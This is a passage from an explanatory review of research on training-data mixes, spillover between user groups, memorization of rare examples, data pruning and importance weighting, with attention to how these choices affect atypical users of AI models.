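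Spillover can also go in only one direction. In the skin-lesion data, the fit suggests that training on images of older patients helps with younger patients, but not the reverse. One possible reason is that 31% of the older patients' lesions were malignant, compared with 8% of the younger patients', so the older group supplies most of the cancer examples.

The exponents are all well below 1, and most are below 0.2, so by the calculation above, the average loss should hardly depend on the mix. The experiments mostly fit this prediction. The average loss rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the data in the photo task, and when older patients made up less than 20% in the skin task. Between those extremes, a developer can help a small group considerably without raising the average loss much. But once the group makes up a modest share of the training set, adding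 more of its data probably won't lower the average loss much either.

### Weighting and pilot samples

A developer who can't collect more data can give the small group's examples more weight. Rolf and colleagues tested this method, called importance weighting, on all five datasets, and tested group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the largest group loss, on the two image datasets. Both methods helped most when a group had almost no data and helped less as the mix approached the best one. On the image datasets, group DRO reduced group losses more than importance weighting did and sometimes lowered the average loss too. Importance weighting had little effect on the course and census data and made predictions of book ratings worse.

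Weights can't fully make up for missing data. Counting each of 100 examples nine times gives a group as much influence as 900 examples would, but the model still has only 100 distinct examples from that group to learn from. Rolf and colleagues prove a version of this. However much emphasis we choose to put on each group, we get the least noisy estimate of the overall loss by adjusting the number of examples from each group and using weights that depend only on how much the loss varies within each group.

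A developer could choose a mix before collecting a full dataset by fitting the formula to a small pilot sample. Rolf and colleagues simulated this with 2,500 history reviews and 2,500 fantasy reviews. They chose the mix with the lowest forecast loss for the worst-served group, drew new training sets of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews, and repeated the procedure ten times. On average, the worst-served group did better than with an equal split or a mix that matched the population, and the population's loss was no higher.

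The individual forecasts were very unstable, though. For a new set of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share of history ranged from 0.002%, which is less than one review, to 82%. With hindsight, the best share was about 7%. History is also the smaller of the two genres, so helping the worst-served group here meant collecting more from the larger group, which shows that small groups don't always have the highest error.

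### Where the formula breaks down

The simple rule for the best mix works only if every group has the same exponent, but the fitted exponents differ. In the census data, the exponent is 0.02 for women and 0.21 for men. When exponents differ, the best mix changes with the size of the dataset. Rolf and colleagues also warn that many different parameter values can fit the same results, which helps to explain the unstable forecasts. They fitted the curves only to training sets with a minimum number of examples per group, from 50 in the course and census data to 2,500 for Goodreads, so the formula may not describe a group that supplies a dozen examples.

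A more serious problem is the assumption that extra data never hurt. The skin-lesion archive combines several studies, and the largest, called SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images. When the researchers left SONIC out, the model's AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks malignant lesions above benign ones, rose from 0.890 to 0.905 on lesions from the other studies. All of SONIC's lesions are benign, and the images contain colorful dots, so a model can do well on them by recognizing the dots without learning anything about cancer.

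*When More is Less* (2023) points to the same danger with hospital data. Adding a second hospital's data lowered accuracy for the worst-served group in 43% of cases, even though the models were tested on patients from the added hospital. If one hospital has sicker patients, a model may learn to recognize the hospital instead of the disease. Similarly, if most of the eye-typed requests in a dataset are about medical care, a model may start to read clipped wording as a sign of a medical question. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) describes the general problem in healthcare as a trade-off, in which more data help but each new source also makes the training data less like the patients the model will serve.

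Rolf, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Striving for data-model efficiency*, looked for this kind of harm systematically. They describe two ways in which it can arise:

- The model may be too simple to fit both groups, as when they have to share an intercept. A more flexible model solves this.
- Both groups may follow the same rule, but one group's data may be noisier. A small or moderate amount of the noisy data hurts the other group, while a very large amount helps it. The researchers suggest reweighting here, because separate models would give up the eventual benefit.

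In the tests on book reviews, adding data from the other genre often helped at first but began to hurt once the target genre had plenty of its own. The harm was small, but it still counts against the curb-cut argument because typical users are the group with plenty of data.

Larger models may not avoid the problem, even though they have more capacity to fit every group. Rolf, Packer and colleagues tested this with language models that detected toxic comments about women, men, Christians and Muslims. Larger models sometimes reduced the harm, but adding layers sometimes made it worse, even though deeper models tended to be more accurate overall. All the models were tiny by current standards, so the result may not hold for modern chatbots.

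### Adding languages to a language model

Languages offer a large-scale test of what happens when people want the same thing but express it differently. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models of up to 8 billion parameters on math problems and on API calling, which means turning a user's request into the right software command. They kept the English examples fixed and added translations of them.

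Adding one language improved results in *English* in 75% of comparisons. The median gain was 3.4 percentage points in math and 0.9 points in API calling. With more languages, scores for widely used languages leveled off, while those for languages with less data tended to keep rising. The only clear decline was in the smallest model's API-calling scores, which slipped after four or five languages. That model has 0.6 billion parameters.

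This is some of the best evidence for positive spillover from unusual expression. The added examples were translations of existing problems, so the gain must have come from the different wording or from extra practice. The study can't fully separate the two because it didn't compare the translations with an equal number of English paraphrases. The results also fit the distinction between adding and replacing data. Dhaliwal and colleagues cite earlier studies in which other languages replaced English examples, and larger replacements could lower performance in English.

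Results from pretraining are less encouraging. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 experiments for *ATLAS* and fitted a formula that, like Rolf's, separates a language's own data from data in other languages. They also compared models trained half on one language and half on another with models trained on a single language. A score of zero meant that the second language neither helped nor hurt. The average score was −0.23 for pairs of languages that share a writing system and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so the languages in a typical pair interfered with each other.

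How much language A helped language B was almost unrelated to how much B helped A (a correlation of −0.11 across all pairs). English was among the languages that helped others most, but it gained less from them. If the same holds for users, typical users' data may help atypical users more than atypical users' data helps typical users.

A larger model can make up for some of the interference. Longpre and colleagues estimate that a developer who quadruples the number of languages can avoid losses with a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much total data. Each language then needs 32% less data than before. This is a benefit of sharing, but only for a developer who can pay for the larger model.

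Their fits also show a weakness in Rolf's shared term, which treats all other data alike even though it matters a lot whose data the developer adds. On held-out mixtures of languages, a formula with only the language's own data explained 64% of the variation in loss. Adding the total amount of other data raised that to only 66%, while separate terms for particular languages raised it to 82%.

### Mixing skills in fine-tuning

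For fine-tuning on different kinds of tasks, Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, convert other domains' data into an equivalent amount of a domain's own:

$$L_i \approx C_i\,\big(N_i + k_i\,N_{\text{other}}^{\,a_i}\big)^{-\beta_i} + E_i$$

Here $N_i$ is the amount of data from domain $i$, $N_{\text{other}}$ is the amount from all the others, and the remaining symbols are constants to fit. On average, the mixes chosen this way had perplexity (a measure of prediction error) only 0.66% higher than the best mixes found by trial and error. The best mix also changed with the total amount of data, as we would expect if domains have different exponents.

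The formula is weaker evidence about spillover itself. For each domain, the researchers fitted five constants to only five measurements. They also kept the amount of other data fixed, so the measurements can't show how the benefit grows as that amount increases.

One of their experiments does bear directly on replacement. They trained a medical question-answering model on 10 million tokens (chunks of text), 68% from general instructions and 32% from medical questions. It scored 76.8%, against 76.4% for a model trained on the same amount of purely medical data. A reliable gain would contradict Rolf's formula, but a difference of 0.4 points could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that about two thirds of the medical data could be replaced with general data without a visible drop in score.

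Li and colleagues also reweighted Tulu 3, a public collection of fine-tuning data. Llama 3.1 70B's average score over six tests rose from 61.1 to 63.8, and its coding score rose from 44.5 to 68.3. Its score for following precise instructions fell from 65.3 to 51.2, even though the new mix gave that skill more weight. The researchers had to repeat the same few examples to reach the target share, and they suspect that the model overfitted to them. Repeating a small group's data to give it more weight carries the same risk. Repetition may be safer in pretraining. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) estimates that the best number of repetitions was 35 for one scarce source and 17 for another, and attributes the lack of overfitting to the generic data mixed in with them.

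In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) used 52 existing language models to estimate how training data from one domain helps or hinders learning in another. Math data was associated with faster improvement in coding, and books and encyclopedias with slower improvement. They then trained small models on the mixes that their estimates ranked best and worst for coding. At 150 million parameters, the loss was 17% lower with the top-ranked mix than with an equal mix, and 22% higher with the bottom-ranked mix. They studied only pretraining and leave open whether the same pairs of domains help each other in fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

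Developers shouldn't expect too much precision from any of these laws. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues, who found that no mixing method they examined consistently beat sampling every domain equally, because the formulas left out interactions between domains. *DomainPilot* (2026), a fine-tuning method, still fits each domain separately and leaves interactions for future work.

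Domains such as math and code are also imperfect stand-ins for groups of users. A math problem rarely looks like a coding problem, so the prompt usually shows which skill is needed. The necklace question doesn't show who is asking, so changing the mix of training data would change which group's answer the model gives.

For preference data, the closest evidence is about data quality. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a small starting set barely improved a reward model, whereas adding curated pairs improved it steadily. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 of the curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The experiment didn't separate the pairs by who supplied them, so the uncurated pairs may have helped so little because of careless labels, conflicting preferences or redundancy.

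## What is lost when hard and rare examples are removed?

Skywork's uncurated pairs helped so little that a developer might reasonably conclude that most data can be discarded. Such a cleanup can easily remove unusual examples. A line like "!! Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??" looks like junk, and it may be the only example of its kind in the dataset. How much removing it harms the model depends on how many future requests will look like it, and on whether the model could have learned to handle them from other examples.

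### Why a single rare example can matter

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) offers an explanation for why neural networks do well despite fitting nearly all of their training labels, including the wrong ones, when the textbook view is that fitting oddities should make a model worse. Feldman treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as photos of different bird species from different angles. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, forming a "long tail". In any dataset, some of the rare ones will appear only once. If the model can't predict the label of such an example from the rest of the data, it has to memorize the label or risk getting the whole subpopulation wrong.

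The cost of getting it wrong depends on how common the subpopulation is. A subpopulation with share $\alpha$ appears exactly once among $n$ examples with probability $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$. The expected share of a subpopulation that has appeared once is therefore

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}$$

where the averages run over the possible values of $\alpha$. Feldman proves that each one-off example a model fails to fit adds at least $\tau_1$ to its expected error, compared with the best possible learner.

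One of Feldman's illustrations has 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, and the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a share proportional to $1/i$. In this case, $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, so a subpopulation seen once accounts for roughly one in 100,000 future cases. But about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulations, and a learner that doesn't fit them has about 7 percentage points more error than the best possible learner, whose error is about 15%.

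A developer can't fit only the one-offs that will prove useful, because a single sighting doesn't show whether an example comes from a subpopulation that will turn up again or is a fluke that won't. The model should also fit a one-off whose label may be wrong, as long as that label is still the most likely one. But when a mislabeled example has many correctly labeled neighbors, the model can infer the right label from them, and memorizing the wrong one can do harm.

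This is a good argument for keeping rare phrasings, but it doesn't predict a curb-cut effect. In the theory, a rare example improves predictions only for its own subpopulation. Average error falls because many small groups each gain, while typical users see no change. Feldman also assumes that everyone in a subpopulation has the same correct label, so the theory doesn't cover people who ask the same necklace question but want different answers.

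### Who benefits from memorized examples?

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. They defined the *memorization value* of training example $i$ as the difference it makes to the model's accuracy on that same example:

$$\text{mem}(i) = P_{S}\big[h(x_i) = y_i\big] - P_{S \setminus i}\big[h(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

Here $h$ is the trained model, $P_S$ is the probability when the model trains on the whole dataset $S$, and $P_{S \setminus i}$ is the probability when it trains without example $i$. If 80% of models trained with the "s3v3n" line interpret it correctly, compared with 30% of models trained without it, the line's memorization value is 0.5. An ordinary example has a value near zero, because the model would have learned the same thing from the rest of the data.

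The *influence value* measures the effect on a different example, $j$, from the test set:

$$\text{infl}(i,j) = P_{S}\big[h(x_j) = y_j\big] - P_{S \setminus i}\big[h(x_j) = y_j\big]$$

Calculating these values by removing one example at a time would have taken millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data, and for each example compared the models trained with it to those trained without it.

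On ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories, about 32% of the training images had memorization values of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The difference is modest, perhaps because the memorized images included mislabeled ones as well as rare but correctly labeled ones.

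To see where the benefit went, the researchers looked for strong links between individual images in CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 categories. They found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training image raised the chance of classifying a particular test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs covered 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those depended on a single training image. The researchers then trained 100 models with the influential training images and 100 without them. The last row of the table follows from the other two:

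| Test images | Full training set | Influential images removed |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| The 888 influenced images | 72.1% | 45.4% |
| The other 9,112 | 76.4% | 76.3% |

Nearly all of the loss was on test images that resembled a removed image. The change on the other 91% was within the range of chance, so removing the examples hardly affected common cases.

The test could have missed training images that each help many test images slightly, because Feldman and Zhang chose images for their large effects on particular test images. Some of the pairs also reflect how people assembled the dataset, since those with influence values above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photos taken together. But more than 80% of the pairs had lower values, and most of those simply looked alike.

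A model can lose the benefit of rare examples even if the developer deletes nothing. Privacy protections that limit the effect of any one person's data also limit memorization, and compressing a model can do the same. Feldman and Zhang expect both techniques to hurt underrepresented groups most. Feldman cites a classifier of house numbers that scored 82.7% with privacy protection and 92.8% without it.

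Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, ran a similar removal test on DistilBERT, a small language model. When they removed the most memorized 30% of a set of movie-review sentences, accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 points for random removal. Two other language tasks gave results in the same direction. Many of the memorized sentences expressed an opinion indirectly, such as a negative review that opens by praising a film's "tremendous promise". Classifying these sentences is fairly similar to inferring intent from unusual wording. But the accuracy figures cover the whole test set, so they don't show whether the model got worse at ordinary reviews.

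Zheng and Jiang estimated memorization with influence functions, a mathematical shortcut that avoids retraining. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) warn in *SoK*, a survey of research on memorization, that these estimates often agree poorly with actual retraining in deep networks. But poor estimates would make the removed set more like a random one, so they probably led Zheng and Jiang to understate the difference from random removal.

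The benefit may extend beyond near copies. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained networks to add three handwritten digits. They included ten unfamiliar characters in the training data, each with its own value and each appearing only once. The test sums contained two of these characters, which had never appeared together in training.

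Networks that processed each image separately before combining the results had a test loss of 0.14 to 0.18 when they memorized the characters. When a penalty on large weights prevented memorization, their loss was 0.64 to 2.87. A network that mixed the three images from the start had a loss of about 23 either way. By analogy, a model that learned "s3v3n" from one user and "EQ-uals" from another might handle a third user who writes both.

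Every test sum contained the rare characters, so this is evidence of a wider benefit among unusual requests but doesn't show one for ordinary requests. Zhou and colleagues also note that memorization can do harm if the rare examples are mislabeled or coincide by chance with something irrelevant.

### Scoring examples by difficulty

Data pruning removes training examples according to a score. Usually a developer trains a preliminary model, scores every example, keeps the highest-scoring fraction and trains a new model on it. Most scores try to measure difficulty:

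| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| EL2N | How far the model's predictions are from the correct label early in training |
| GraNd | How strongly the example would change the model's parameters early in training |
| Forgetting | How often the model learns the example and then gets it wrong again |
| Dynamic uncertainty | How much the probability of the correct label fluctuates during training |
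| Memorization | How much the example's presence improves accuracy on itself |
| Prototype distance | How far the example is from the center of its nearest cluster |

EL2N, for instance, is the length of the model's error vector:

$$\text{EL2N}(x,y) = \lVert p(x) - y \rVert_2$$

Here $p(x)$ lists the probabilities the model gives to the possible labels, and $y$ has a 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. With three possible labels, if the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.90 and the others 0.05 each, the score is 0.12. If it gives the correct label 0.10 and a wrong one 0.85, the score is 1.24. High scores go to both valid but unusual examples and carelessly labeled ones, as DPO's largest weights do. Prototype distance is the only score in the table that works without labels.

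Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, studied when it is better to keep the hard examples. In their theory, a simple classifier learns from examples labeled by a "teacher", and the hardest examples lie closest to the teacher's dividing line. Keeping the hard examples is better when there are many examples for each parameter of the model, while keeping the easy ones is better when there are few.

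Easy examples show roughly where the line between categories runs, while hard ones help place it exactly. With plenty of data, a model gets the rough position right anyway, so more easy examples add little. With scarce data, a model trained only on borderline cases overfits to them and misses the basic pattern. Sorscher and colleagues also found that hard examples became more useful than easy ones as data increased when they trained an image network on subsets of CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten categories.

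The gains were small on ImageNet, where the researchers kept the hardest images by various scores. The table shows how often the correct label was among the model's five best guesses:

| Share of images kept | Random | Memorization | Prototype distance | EL2N (20 models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.9% | 90.7% | 90.5% | 89.7% |
| 60% | 88.2% | 89.0% | 88.5% | 88.7% |

Training on every image gave 90.8% accuracy. Accuracy varied by about half a point in either direction between repeated runs of the same model, so discarding the least memorized fifth of the images did not measurably reduce it. But no score produced a better model than the full dataset did. Hard examples contributed more to accuracy *per example* than easy ones, which saves computing time but doesn't show that a model improves when it sees fewer easy ones.

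Pretrained models needed much less data. An image model pretrained on a larger collection did at least as well with 10% of CIFAR-10 as with all of it.

A dataset can be large overall and still contain very little data from one group. The theory treats the data as a single population, so it doesn't cover this case. By the same reasoning, though, a developer with only a few dozen recordings of slurred speech should probably start with representative ones and add the most extreme ones later.

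The scores also become less useful as pruning gets more severe. In the theory, if the preliminary model's dividing line is 10 degrees off the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of the data eventually brings no benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that score-based methods are generally unsuitable for keeping 30% or less of the data.

### Classes that disappear while the average holds up

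Sorscher and colleagues noticed that pruning by any score they tried made the categories less balanced, whether they removed easy images or hard ones. To limit this in their main ImageNet experiments, they guaranteed each category at least half the images it would have had under equal pruning. When they kept 80% of the data, accuracy within each category stayed close to its level with the full dataset, though it fell very slightly in the categories that were already hardest.

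More severe pruning can do much more damage. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) found that pruning by dynamic uncertainty gave some of the best average accuracies on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but very low accuracy on the worst category. When it left only 10% of CIFAR-100, it had removed some categories entirely. It removed the most images from categories in which the model was already least accurate, trading accuracy on those categories for a high average. Other scores did less harm, and a few slightly improved the worst category's accuracy when pruning removed only 10–20% of the images.

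On CIFAR-100, pruning by the forgetting score gave lower average accuracy than random deletion once more than 60% of the images were removed.

Vysogorets and colleagues use a simple case to explain why picking hard examples doesn't necessarily protect a hard category. Two equally common categories lie along a line, and the model has to choose a dividing point between them. One category is tightly clustered, and the other, the hard one, is twice as spread out. The dividing point with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the tight category and 12.1% of the spread-out one, for an average of about 8.5%. Moving the point toward the tight category can equalize the errors at 9.1%, which helps the spread-out category considerably but nearly doubles the tight category's error and slightly raises the average.

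A developer can make ordinary training produce the equalizing point by keeping two random examples from the spread-out category for each one from the tight category. Removing the most typical examples of both categories doesn't have this effect, even if more are removed from the tight one, because the dividing point depends mainly on the examples near it, and those remain.

DRoP, their pruning method, follows from this. It sets a quota for each category and then deletes at random within it. The share of category $k$ to keep is

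$$d_k = \frac{d\,(1-r_k)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_k (1-r_k)\frac{N_k}{N}$$

where $d$ is the share of the whole dataset to keep, $r_k$ is a preliminary model's accuracy on category $k$, $N_k$ is the category's size and $N$ is the total. Take two categories of 1,000 images, with accuracies of 90% and 60%, and a developer who wants to keep half of the data. $Z$ is 0.25, so the developer keeps 20% of the easy category and 80% of the hard one. If a quota comes out above 100%, the method keeps the whole category and divides the excess among the others.

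When Vysogorets and colleagues removed half of CIFAR-100 in this way, the worst category's accuracy rose from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average performance fell by less than 6%. Because the method deletes mostly easy images, the loss in accuracy falls mostly on categories that the model had classified well. In the previous section's terms, the method removes typical data without adding atypical data.

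### Pruning anew in every epoch

Hassan, Khare and Paik (2026), in *RCAP*, choose a new subset for every epoch, or pass through the training data. No example is gone for good, so this saves computing time rather than permanently removing anything. With $K$ examples to keep, category $j$ gets

$$m_j = K\,\frac{\sqrt{\gamma_j E_j}}{\sum_h \sqrt{\gamma_h E_h}}$$

where $\gamma_j$ is the category's share of the data and $E_j$ is its total loss in the previous epoch. The square root is the one in Rolf's rule for the best mix when $p = 1$. It has the same origin, since RCAP also assumes that each category's contribution to the error shrinks in proportion to the number of examples kept. Within each category, the method favors examples with high loss, up to a cap that makes it less likely to keep choosing mislabeled ones.

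The table shows results after removing 90% of the data. Each cell gives the lowest accuracy for any category, followed by the average over categories. CelebA is a hair-color task with two categories, and iNaturalist has 13 groups of species, with 381 to 196,613 images each.

| Dataset | Full data | DRoP | Random subset each epoch | RCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 55.0 / 77.9 | 11.0 / 30.0 | 35.3 / 66.6 | 48.3 / 70.9 |
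| ImageNet | 20.7 / 84.5 | 0.0 / 70.2 | 23.3 / 83.5 | 26.0 / 83.5 |
| CelebA | 90.1 / 92.0 | 89.4 / 91.1 | 84.3 / 89.4 | 91.2 / 91.5 |
| iNaturalist | 69.7 / 83.6 | 65.1 / 78.3 | 0.7 / 70.3 | 68.5 / 83.0 |

Quotas helped greatly on iNaturalist, where a random tenth of the smallest groups leaves the model very little to learn from. On balanced data with less severe pruning, drawing a new random half each epoch did nearly as well as RCAP. On CIFAR-100, it reached 54.0% accuracy on the worst category and 76.8% on average, compared with 55.0% and 76.9% for RCAP.

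DRoP did much worse here than in its own paper. With half of CIFAR-100 removed, the worst category's accuracy was 54.0%, slightly below the 55.0% from full data, and average accuracy fell by more than eight points. Hassan and colleagues used a different network, which had a much higher accuracy on the worst category before any data was removed. DRoP's ten-point gain may depend on starting with a model that is very inaccurate on some categories.

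RCAP's advantage over full data on ImageNet is also less impressive than it looks. Each ImageNet category has only 50 test images, so the rise from 20.7% to 26.0% amounts to fewer than three images in a category.

The averages need care too. They appear to count every category equally, whatever its size (one method that collapsed on iNaturalist scored 7.69%, which is one in 13). This can hide a loss for the majority. CelebA has only two categories, so we can work out the accuracy for the better-served one:

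| CelebA data removed | Worse-served category | Better-served category |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| 70% | 92.2% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 91.2% | 91.7% |

With 70% removed, the worse-served category gained two points and the better-served category lost almost nothing. With 90% removed, the worse-served category gained less and the better-served category lost more than two points. If the better-served category has 85% of the images, average performance weighted by population share fell from 93.4% to 91.6%, while the equally weighted average fell by only half a point.

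On Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds, both categories seem to have gained one or two points after 70% of the data was removed. This is the most encouraging result for typical cases, but it comes from only three runs.

The categories in these experiments are also kinds of answer, such as "cat" or "blond", whereas atypical users differ in how they ask or in which answer they want. A quota for each category would therefore not help a small group whose requests are spread across every category, unless the developer also knew who belonged to the group.

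### What carries over to language models

All of these experiments except Zheng and Jiang's used images or simple synthetic data. The image results from before 2025 are best treated as historical background, because the classifiers were small and many were trained from scratch, whereas a chatbot is pretrained on an enormous amount of text before fine-tuning. The long-tail theory has the most support from language data. Besides Zheng and Jiang's test, Usynin and colleagues cite evidence from large text datasets that many training examples have an outsized effect on a few specific test examples. Sorscher and colleagues and Vysogorets and colleagues tested their methods only on images, and Hassan and colleagues leave language models to future work.

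Developers prune instruction-tuning data, often severely. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that models trained on a selected 10% of the examples beat models trained on all of them in nearly every evaluation. In the ImageNet results, by contrast, pruning at best did no harm. The improvement suggests that the full instruction-tuning collections contained many redundant or poor examples. The gains depended on the selection method. Of two established methods, one did better on a test of general instruction following and the other on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. A developer who picks a method by its overall score therefore also chooses which abilities to favor.

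*Data Pruning by Information Maximization* (2025) reports even deeper cuts to the instruction data for LLaMA2-7B, an older open model. The evaluation included a test of general knowledge and questions in nine languages. Accuracy on the general knowledge test was 51.8% when the model was trained on 5% of the data and 50.2% when it was trained on 1%.

Both papers report results by benchmark, not by user group. A combined score over nine languages could hold steady while performance in one language collapsed, much as dynamic uncertainty's average did on CIFAR-100. The benchmarks might not include anyone who types with their eyes. So these results are good evidence that most instruction data are unnecessary for the average benchmark question, but very weak evidence that the same data are unnecessary for atypical users.

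More direct evidence about groups comes from pretraining, where developers filter web text for quality. A common method scores text by perplexity under a small model and discards text that is hard to predict, which disadvantages anyone whose writing differs from the text used to build the filter. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the usual filtering steps effectively remove minority dialects and languages with little data. It also cites a finding that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and similar text favor writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

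Safety filters can have a similar effect. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) cites several studies in which filters disproportionately flagged text by or about minorities as harmful, and argues that this can limit how well a model understands their dialects. *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that the block list for C4, a widely used collection of web text, is known to remove a disproportionate amount of African American Language.

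*FineVision* (2025), which describes an open dataset for models that handle both images and text, cites a 2024 study that measured how filtering affects the finished model. Keeping only English image captions raised scores on Western-centric benchmarks but reduced the model's cultural understanding and made it worse for underrepresented socioeconomic groups. *FineVision* also tested filtering by quality scores, which generally brought no improvement over training on all the data.

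## Does giving small groups more weight help them, and who pays?

A developer who has kept the unusual examples can also give each of them more weight in training, which requires no new data. But weighting doesn't always work like adding data, because it can have almost no effect on a large network that trains for long enough. When it does help a small group, average accuracy usually falls.

### Correcting a lopsided sample

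Importance weighting is a way to learn about one population from a sample of another. Suppose the examples come from a distribution $p$, but the developer cares about a distribution $q$. Multiplying each example by $q(x)/p(x)$ gives the right average for any quantity $f$, because $p(x)$ cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_p\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,f(x)\right] = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,f(x) = \mathbb{E}_q[f(x)]$$

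In training, $f$ is the loss. Say that 10% of users are atypical but only 10 of 1,000 examples come from them. Each atypical example gets a weight of 0.10/0.01 = 10, and each typical one gets 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. With the error rates from the first section, 40% for atypical users and 10% for typical ones, the true average error is 13%. Here is what the developer would estimate from different samples:

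| Sample of 1,000 | Expected estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 atypical, no weights | 10.3% | 1.0 points |
| 10 atypical, weighted | 13.0% | 1.8 points |
| 100 atypical, no weights needed | 13.0% | 1.0 points |

The weighted estimate is unbiased (right on average) but less stable. One more failure among the ten atypical examples raises it by a percentage point. During training, the same instability can lead the model to fit the quirks of ten people.

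*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes two compromises. A developer can raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0.5, for example, reduces the weight of 10 to 3.2. Or the developer can divide by a blend of the two distributions instead of by $p$ alone. An even blend reduces the same weight to 1.8 and never gives a weight above 2. Both methods make training steadier but introduce some bias toward the population that supplied the data. Neither adds information about the small group, which is why weights can't fully replace a better allocation of examples, as Rolf and colleagues found.

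### Why the effect of weights can fade

The weights given to training examples matter in a simple model because it can't fit every example. A straight line can't pass through every point on a curve, so the weights determine where its errors fall. A large network can often fit every training example, so it doesn't have to fit some worse in order to fit others better.

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained an image network to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 photos of each and up to 256 times as much weight on one class as on the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labeled as dogs. By the end of 1,000 epochs, there was no clear relationship. Networks with different weights agreed on the label of a test image 82% of the time, while networks that differed only in their random starting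 point agreed 78% of the time. (The first figure compares majority votes over nine runs, which makes agreement somewhat easier.)

The same thing happened when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. With extreme weights, though, its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

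Some of the effect remained when training included L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters. Some also remained with batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, but not with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Byrd and Lipton find it unsatisfactory that, with L2 regularization, a weight's real influence depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty. Removing images from one class had a more lasting effect. The network then labeled more test images as the larger class, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't restore the balance.

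Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain why the effect fades. Once a classifier gets every training example right, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, so training keeps scaling up its parameters. Let $R$ be their overall size and $m_i$ the margin of example $i$, which is how far the example lies on the correct side of the dividing line when $R = 1$. In the simplest case, an example with weight $w_i$ contributes

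$$w_i\,e^{-R m_i} = e^{-(R m_i - \log w_i)}$$

to the loss. A weight of 10 therefore has the same effect as shrinking the margin by 2.3/$R$, which approaches zero as $R$ grows. Take an example with a margin of 1 and a weight of 1, and another with a margin of 1.5 and a weight of 10. At $R = 1$, the heavily weighted example contributes six times as much loss as the other. At $R = 10$, it contributes a fifteenth as much. In the end only the examples closest to the line matter, and the line settles where it leaves the widest possible gap on both sides. That position depends on where the examples are and not on their weights.

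Weights do change how quickly training approaches its final solution. Xu and colleagues show that large weights on the examples nearest the decision boundary speed up training. Their bound on the remaining distance to the solution shrinks in proportion to 1/log $t$, where $t$ is the number of training steps, so halving the bound reached after a thousand steps takes a million steps. The weights may therefore still matter when a developer stops training at a normal point.

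Importance weights also keep their effect when no model can fit all the data, as with the necklace question. If nine people prefer the long reply and one prefers the short reply, giving the one a weight of 9 makes the best-fitting probability 50% for each reply, however long training runs. So importance weighting has its most lasting effect where people want different things, and there it only changes how much each person's preference counts.

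Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extend the argument to weights that change during training. (ERM is empirical risk minimization, or ordinary training.) Their reasoning is easiest to follow for a linear model with more parameters than examples:

1. Each training step adds some multiple of each example's input to the parameters. The weights affect only the multiples.
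2. The parameters can therefore move only in directions that the inputs span.
3. If the inputs are independent of one another, exactly one point within reach fits every example.
4. Any method that drives the training loss to zero must end at that point.

For example, suppose a model has three parameters that all start at zero, and it trains on an input (1, 0, 0) with target 1 and an input (0, 1, 0) with target 2. Training ends with the parameters at (1, 2, 0), however the two examples are weighted.

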